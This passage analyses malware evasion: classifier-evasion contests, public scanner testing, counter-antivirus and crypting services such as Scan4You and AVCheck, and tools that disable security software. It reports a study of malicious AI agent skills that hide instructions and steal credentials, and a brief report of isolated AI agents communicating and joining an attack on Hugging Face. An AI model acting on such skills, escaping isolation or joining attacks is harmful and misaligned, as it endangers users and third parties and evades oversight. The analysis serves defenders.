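The organisers' figures can make the defences look stronger than they were. CUJO AI reports that the best classifiers were evaded less than 0.2% of the time across almost 90,000 submissions. But the third-placed entrant made 64% of the queries in SECRET's table. The 0.2% rate mostly reflects how many failed attempts people were willing to make, and a skilled attacker would have a far better chance of evading detection with each file.

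None of this measures cooperation directly. More than half of those who answered a survey after the 2021 contest had entered in teams. Kaspersky, a security company, put two data scientists and a security expert on its malware team. But the organisers did not publish scores by team size, and contest teams have fewer problems than criminal ones because their members need not fear informers. Rival entrants also had no reason to share anything until the contest was over. If all the 2021 entrants had pooled their altered files, they would have scored at least 196 and perhaps as much as 300. The exact score is unknown because the published totals do not show whether different people succeeded on different programs.

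### Contest files on a public scanner

Organisers and entrants uploaded contest files to VirusTotal to see how antivirus products would respond. CUJO AI tested ten of the 2020 programs. On average, 79% of products flagged the originals and 62% flagged SECRET's altered versions. Repackaging the originals with ordinary archiving software, which requires no knowledge of any classifier, lowered the average to 53%. For the 2021 programs, SECRET measured a fall in the detection rate from 73.15% to 48.85%.

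The entrants had not designed their files to evade these products, so the drops in detection are evidence that contest methods transfer to them. The drops do not show that the altered malware would succeed against a particular victim, because about half of the products still detected it. CUJO AI also cautions that comparisons based on VirusTotal have limits.

Disguising different malicious programs in the same way has a drawback for attackers because it makes the programs more alike. SECRET (2020) found this when the team hid programs inside the same outer program and added the same text to them. In the 2020 contest, the 50 original programs belonged to 30 malware families, but antivirus products assigned 20 of the altered versions to a single family.

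Stateful defences with a shared history have trouble linking partners who work on very different programs, unless the partners use the same disguise. Ceschin and colleagues suggest that a defender could use one detected file to find the others, so the attackers would have to evade detection every time. Partners could avoid this by varying the disguise, but they would then have to do some of the work that sharing was supposed to save.

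### Signs of malware development

Like the contestants, malware authors can use public scanners to test a program before releasing it. Graziano and colleagues looked for such tests among submissions to a public sandbox in 2015, and Heqing Huang and colleagues studied Android malware on public scanners in 2016. Both groups looked for series of similar submissions, since a developer who tests each version uploads related files.

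Suppose one account submits four similar files in an afternoon. Thirty products flag the first, 22 the second, 9 the third and 2 the fourth. The files' similarity suggests a common origin, and the falling number of detections suggests that someone is using the results to make the program harder to detect. A victim who uploads a suspicious attachment would normally send one finished file.

SECRET and CUJO AI both uploaded original malware and then versions that fewer products detected, so they could look like malware developers in the scanner's records. A programmer trying to clear a false alarm on legitimate software would produce similar records. Because this pattern does not prove a crime, researchers who count cases of malware development need other evidence, such as whether the final version later appears in an attack.

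Linking accounts is even harder. If the last two files came from a second account, that account might belong to the same developer, a partner, or a victim who had received the third version.

Testing in public also exposes attackers' work, because scanning services pass samples to antivirus companies. Each test gives defenders a copy of an unfinished program, and a long series shows them which changes the author is trying. In the model of a shared method that stops working once exposed, every public test would count as a use and carry an unusually high risk of exposure. Public scanners are therefore most useful for malware that the attacker expects to use quickly, and more patient attackers have a reason to pay for private testing.

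A malware author who tested privately would leave only a finished file that no product flagged, with no series of earlier submissions. Some of the initially undetected files that Joyce and colleagues collected may have come from such authors.

### Methods outside the laboratory

Much of the academic work on evasion uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each feature would alter a classifier's score. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues question whether attackers use gradients. Their evidence includes the phishing pages that NIST cites, whose makers relied on simple image edits.

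Other evidence about malware supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker. Elastic states that real attackers more often evade detection by changing a program's source code or how they compile it than by editing the finished file. Elastic has long experience with malware but gives no figures. SECRET won in 2021 mainly with disguises that malware authors had long used against antivirus products, and SECRET argues that such methods remain effective and efficient.

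Contest results cannot show how common each method is among criminals. Entrants had only the finished programs, so they could not use what Elastic considers the more usual approach, changing the source code. Not all entrants avoided optimisation. Mosquera used an automated search and, against classifiers whose details he knew, methods that exploit the features with the most influence on the score.

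If most attackers do use simple methods, the theory of pooled queries applies to fewer of them.

### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

In the field study *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate coordination in a newer kind of malicious software. They examined skills, which are add-ons for AI coding agents. A skill contains written instructions for the agent and sometimes scripts, and it runs with all the user's privileges. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two public registries. An automated search flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and 762 of these did something suspicious when run in isolation. Two reviewers then confirmed 157 as malicious.

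Neither registry vetted skills for security, so these attackers did not have to evade a malware classifier to get their skills listed. Only 15 of the 157 skills hid their code, perhaps because the attackers were under no pressure to hide it. That figure is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would behave if a classifier checked every skill.

By coordination, Liu and colleagues mean the deliberate combination of several techniques within one skill, not cooperation between attackers. One of their tests asked whether skills that collect passwords and other credentials also tend to send data to an outside server:

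| | Sends data out | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Collects credentials | 58 | 43 |
| Does not | 21 | 35 |

The odds of sending data out were 2.24 times as high for skills that collected credentials (58/43) as for the rest (21/35). The probability of an association at least this strong arising by chance (the p-value) was 0.020.

Liu and colleagues write that this result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. A p-value of 0.020 would pass only with at most two comparisons, but their data contain 91 pairs of techniques. With 91 comparisons, the threshold would be about 0.0005.

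The test also assumes that the skills are independent, but a single publisher made 85 of the 157 from one template. That publisher made at least 83 of the 101 skills that collect credentials. The association may therefore reflect one author's habits more than a strategy that many attackers share.

Some of the skills show signs of coordination in the wider sense. One family of skills came from three publishers that used the same software packages and infrastructure. The study does not test whether these publishers were partners, one person with three accounts, or strangers who copied the same code. In another case, one skill removed traces of an attack while its companion helped to avoid detection.

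All 85 skills in the large campaign imitated well-known brands, but they had 26 lines in common, so a simple search for repeated text could have found them together. As with the shared disguises in the contests, reuse saved the attacker work but gave defenders a way to link the skills. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

The confirmed malicious skills may be only a small part of the total. The reviewers examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and judged that 93.2% contained malicious behaviour that the one-minute test had not triggered. If that share held for all 4,130, about 3,850 more skills would be malicious, and a single publisher's 85 would no longer be a large share of the total.

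## Police and industry reports on shared evasion services

Malware authors can pay a counter-antivirus service to run a file through many antivirus products and report which ones flag it, without sharing the file with the products' makers. A crypting service disguises the file, usually by encrypting the malicious code and wrapping it in a small program that decrypts it when run. According to Digitpatrox, criminals usually have their malware disguised, then test it, and release it only once the products no longer detect it.

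Most public knowledge of these services comes from police, courts and security vendors. These sources have evidence that academic researchers lack, but police and security vendors also benefit when the services they oppose look important.

### How a market replaces trust

Customers of a shared evasion service deal only with its operator, so they don't have to trust one another as attackers who pool knowledge directly do. A counter-antivirus service pools access to detectors, so no customer has to buy and maintain dozens of products. A crypting service pools methods of disguising malware, but each customer receives only a finished file and may never learn the method. Both services charge for use, which prevents free riding.

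Customers of a shared evasion service split a considerable amount of work. According to *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, by the antivirus company Trend Micro, the operator of such a service has to run around 100 virtual machines with different antivirus products, keep the products up to date, and stop them from reporting to their makers. Scan4You, which began in 2009, charged 15 cents for one scan or $30 a month for 100,000. Trend Micro estimates that it earned about $15,000 a month in 2013, the equivalent of 500 monthly subscriptions or 100,000 single scans. In the pooling formula, maintaining the machines is a large shared part S, and uploading a file is a tiny individual part P. Some experienced criminals pay for all of the work themselves, such as Rove Digital, a gang that profited from fake clicks on advertisements and had its own internal service.

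A customer still has to trust the operator not to sell the file or give it to the police. Other customers are less of a risk than partners would be, because an undercover officer who signs up learns how the service works but doesn't see anyone else's files, but an operator who cooperates with the police can expose every customer at once. An operator's reputation therefore matters a great deal, and Trend Micro notes that Scan4You's operators had worked with long-established criminal businesses since at least 2006.

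### Testing that leaves no query history

Antivirus products can send their makers information about the files they scan. The operator of a counter-antivirus service turns this reporting off or blocks it with a firewall, and scans files with a copy of the product on their own machine. The maker therefore receives no queries for a stateful defence to compare, and may first see the malware when the finished version reaches a victim.

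One case suggests that an attacker may need only a few tests. The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S* summarises the plea documents of Jurijs Martisevs, one of Scan4You's two operators. Before a breach of a national retailer in November 2013, the attackers submitted versions of their card-stealing malware four times in two weeks, then released it over the Black Friday weekend. Each upload went to about 30 products, so the attackers got roughly 120 verdicts, for 60 cents at the single-scan price.

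Even if every maker had seen all four files, Chen and colleagues' defence would not have raised an alert, because it needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison. Attackers who need so few tests would also save few queries by pooling them with others. They gain more from the service's secrecy and range of products. The Daily Beast does not report how many products flagged each version, so the case doesn't show that testing made the malware harder to detect.

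Private testing can reveal more to security companies than customers expect. In 2012 Scan4You began to check web addresses against Trend Micro's reputation service. That service runs on Trend Micro's own servers, so the company received every such check, even though Scan4You usually kept feedback about files switched off. Trend Micro first noticed the traffic when queries about malicious web pages came from a few internet addresses in Latvia minutes before criminals began to use those pages. In *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, Trend Micro says that in many cases it could block new malicious domains before attackers had used them.

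Scan4You's customers looked to Trend Micro like a single user at a Latvian internet provider, whereas Sybil accounts make one attacker look like many users. The common source made the service easy to monitor, but separate attacks were harder to distinguish because the checks of unrelated customers arrived together.

If a maker kept part of its classifier on its own servers, a testing service would have to send the maker some information about each file or leave that part untested. Leaving it untested would make a clean result less reliable for predicting whether the file would be detected on a victim's computer.

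### The AVCheck seizure

On 27 May 2025, Dutch, US and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police, in *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, describe as one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, reports the seizure of four domains and their server. The Hacker News (2025) lists the domains as AVCheck.net, Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru. The authorities therefore acted against both services that test malware against antivirus software and services that disguise it. The takedown was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against services that support malware.

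Investigators bought services from the sites undercover, analysed what they received, and concluded that the sites served criminals. They also examined email addresses and other data that, according to the Department of Justice, connected the sites to known ransomware groups. The Dutch police say they gathered evidence over several years about the administrators and users of AVCheck and of two crypting services they call related, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru. They don't publish their evidence that AVCheck is connected to the crypting services.

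According to FBI court filings described in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, members of the ransomware group Ryuk used Cryptor.biz. The FBI linked one person who worked on developing the Ryuk malware to several accounts at multiple counter-antivirus and crypting services. It also associated Cryptor.biz with at least 37 other investigations across 29 of its field offices.

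The 37 investigations are good evidence that many criminals used the same supplier. They don't show how many customers it had, because one customer could appear in several investigations and most customers may appear in none. The evidence also consists of allegations in warrant applications, made before any defendant could dispute them.

The accounts differ on when investigators obtained the email addresses. Arghire, in *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement*, writes that they came from the database police seized with the service. But The Record dates the warrant applications to 15 May, twelve days before the seizure, and the Department of Justice cites court documents for the link to ransomware groups. Investigators therefore probably had some of this evidence before the seizure, and the database may have added more.

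The Dutch police also built a fake AVCheck login page. According to Digitpatrox, the page went up before the takedown and warned people who tried to log in about the legal risks of using the service. The market depends on trust, and a customer who has seen a fake login page has reason to suspect that the police run the next service too, even if they don't. The police have not reported how many users saw the warning or what those users did afterwards.

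In January 2026 Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol Airport on suspicion of operating AVCheck. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that he had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of AVCheck's takedown. The Russian magazine Хакер adds in *Голландская полиция арестовала создателя AVCheck* (2026) that police seized his data storage devices and that prosecutors link him to two companies through which he allegedly gave malware developers access to the service.

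### Scan4You in court

The evidence about Scan4You is older but firmer, because one operator admitted the facts and a jury heard the case against the other.

| | Scan4You | AVCheck and the crypting sites |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 2009 to May 2017 | More than a decade, until May 2025 |
| Reported scale | Thousands of users, millions of files | 37 other investigations linked to one crypting site |
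| Reported price | 15 cents a scan, or $30 a month for 100,000 | $15 to $1,000 for crypting services in general |
| Main basis | Guilty plea, trial, Trend Micro's records | Warrant applications, police statements |
| Outcome | Two operators convicted in 2018 | Seizure in 2025, one arrest in 2026 |

The prices are not comparable. The Record says the price ranges from $15 to $1,000 depending on how many tests a customer wants, but it uses "crypting" to mean testing, while the Department of Justice uses the word to mean disguising malware. It is also unclear from the figures for scale which operation was larger.

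Martisevs handled advertising, technical support and franchising. His partner, Ruslans Bondars, oversaw the technical side and received half the proceeds. Trend Micro names seven smaller services that resold Scan4You's scans, some to Spanish or German speakers. Because these services were not independent suppliers, a criminal who checked a file with three of them would have learned little more than from one.

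Scan4You also connected directly to other criminal products. According to the U.S. Department of Justice in *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, the developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit, built Scan4You's scanning into the toolkit. Anyone who used Citadel could then test their malware privately without visiting Scan4You's website.

Bondars argued on appeal that he could not have conspired with customers because he had never communicated directly with them. Judge Diaz (2020), writing for a three-judge court in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, rejected this argument. Dealing at a distance spares criminals from having to trust one another, but a person can join a conspiracy without knowing all its members. The operators had also advertised on hacking forums, made agreements with prolific hackers and used the service for their own malware. Diaz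 compared the case to that of a man who sold blank plastic cards, knowing that others turned them into counterfeit credit cards.

The Department of Justice reports that one customer of the service tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million card numbers, costing one retailer about $292 million. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in fraud losses. At sentencing, the court found a total loss of $20.5 billion.

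These sums do not measure how much Scan4You helped its customers evade detection. The retailer's attackers might have got past its antivirus software without testing, in which case the service contributed nothing to the $292 million. But if their first version would have failed and the fourth succeeded because of the tests, the service was essential. The prosecution had to prove that Bondars knowingly helped, but not how much he helped.

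Comparing customers with other criminals would not show how much a testing service helps malware evade detection, because careful criminals may be more likely both to pay for tests and to write good malware. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of customers' files evade a given product on release, compared with 40% of other criminals' files. The service could account for all of the 20-percentage-point difference or none of it. A better comparison would follow the same developers before and after they lost access. The seizure of AVCheck on 27 May 2025 created an opportunity to do this, but the police and the Department of Justice report no evasion rates from before or after it.

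### What customers did next

Trend Micro expected many of Scan4You's customers to move to the main rival still online. But that rival's requests to check web addresses stayed roughly flat in May and June 2017, so Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's users had apparently stopped using public counter-antivirus services.

The data support only the narrower conclusion that customers did not move to this rival in noticeable numbers within a few weeks. Trend Micro saw a sample of web-address checks and had no count of the files that customers tested elsewhere. Some customers may have set up their own machines or found a service that sent nothing to Trend Micro. The Record reports that by 2025 criminals had used the sites in the AVCheck case for more than a decade, so at least part of that operation existed while Scan4You was running. Trend Micro's comparison of the largest services did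 not include AVCheck.

Police and courts have also acted against some customers and resellers. In 2018, a British court sentenced the owner of Refud.me, which resold Scan4You's scans, to two years in prison. Trend Micro also cites a June 2017 Europol operation against customers of counter-antivirus and crypting services, which led to six arrests and 36 interviews. Interviewing customers may deter those who would not have feared arrest if police pursued only operators.

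Operation Endgame continued after the AVCheck seizure, with a week of action in June 2026 that disabled 326 servers and 142 domains (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). That week's targets were three kinds of malware that criminals rented or sold to others, and Eurojust names no counter-antivirus service among them. Antipov's *$500 в неделю — и антивирус ничего не найдет* ("$500 a week, and the antivirus will find nothing") (2026) reported that in August 2026 specialist sellers were still disguising other people's malware, with regular updates by subscription. An advertisement with that promise shows that someone is offering a disguise, but it is poor evidence that the disguise works.

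The takedowns have shut down particular suppliers, but the trade in evasion services continues. They may still make it harder to run such a service, since each new operator has to set up machines and earn a reputation.

### Tools found across rival gangs

Evasion services sell to anyone who pays, and competing gangs also use some of the same tools. In 2025 the security software vendors ESET and Sophos reported finding tools for disabling security software in attacks by rival ransomware groups. ESET traced a tool that the gang RansomHub had supplied to its affiliates, who carry out attacks for a share of the ransom, and found it in attacks involving three other gangs. Sophos found that different groups used different builds of a tool, rather than copies of one leaked file.

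Explanations for the matching code are inferences, since gangs might exchange tools, buy from the same developer or steal from each other. ESET concluded that a single affiliate working for all four gangs had carried out a set of the attacks it examined. If so, much of the apparent cooperation between gangs was one person using the same tools for each. Sophos took the separate builds as a sign that groups shared tools and technical knowledge, but a common supplier who made a new build for each buyer could leave the same traces. Both companies learn mainly from incidents that their own products and staff encounter, so they can't tell how common the practice is overall.

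Disabling a detector is also different from evading its classifier. These tools typically use high-level access to the operating system to shut down the security software, after which the classifier produces no output. A successful shutdown does not show whether the classifier would have recognised the ransomware, so it should not count towards an evasion rate. A more accurate classifier would not help once the attacker has switched it off. The defender would have to protect the software from interference and raise an alarm if it unexpectedly stops reporting.

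The tool must itself evade detection before it can disable anything. Sophos found that attackers had disguised such tools with a commercial packing service that other criminals use for unrelated families of malware. This is the clearest link between the two kinds of sharing. The shared packing service helps the tool get past the detector, and the tool then disables the detector, so the malware that follows might need no disguise.

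Software agents may be able to share tools more easily than gangs, which depend on suppliers and affiliates to pass tools between them. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The case did not involve a malware classifier.

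### When a shared disguise becomes a signature

A disguise that many customers use gives defenders something to look for, as SECRET's did in the contests. A crypting service can create the same weakness if the wrapper that restores the malicious code is similar in every customer's file, because an analyst who examines one file can then write a rule that detects them all.

Like any shared method, a wrapper is exposed sooner when more files use it. If 50 customers each release 20 files a day, and each file carries the same 0.001 risk of exposing the wrapper as in the earlier model, the wrapper lasts about one day on average.

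The seller can respond by replacing the wrapper. At the advertised price of $500 a week, fifty customers would pay about $3,570 a day in total, so the seller could issue a new wrapper every day as long as making one cost less than that. This may be why sellers offer subscriptions with regular updates instead of a single finished wrapper. Blocking wrappers sooner can hurt the seller financially even if customers rarely notice, because the seller then has to replace them more often.

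New wrappers don't protect files already in circulation. If an organisation keeps old files or their fingerprints, a rule for last week's wrapper can still find last week's infections. Sellers can reduce this risk by giving each customer a different wrapper, but designing fifty separate wrappers would use up much of the saving from sharing. Generating variants automatically is cheaper, but the variants may share features that a classifier can learn from many samples, even when no fixed rule matches them all.

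A signature for a wrapper that only criminals use can justify blocking a file at once. But some legitimate developers also pack their programs to make them smaller or harder to copy, so a rule that flags all packing would raise false alarms. A label based on the wrapper can also hide whether the file contains a password stealer or ransomware, which call for different responses. The malware is easier to identify once it is unpacked, because the wrapper changes how the file looks but not what the malware does. A detector that watches the program run can therefore catch malware from customers whose wrappers have nothing in common.

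Criminals who have never met, and whose files share no bytes, may still use the same evasion service. The service's records can expose them, and changing the wrapper on their files does not prevent this.
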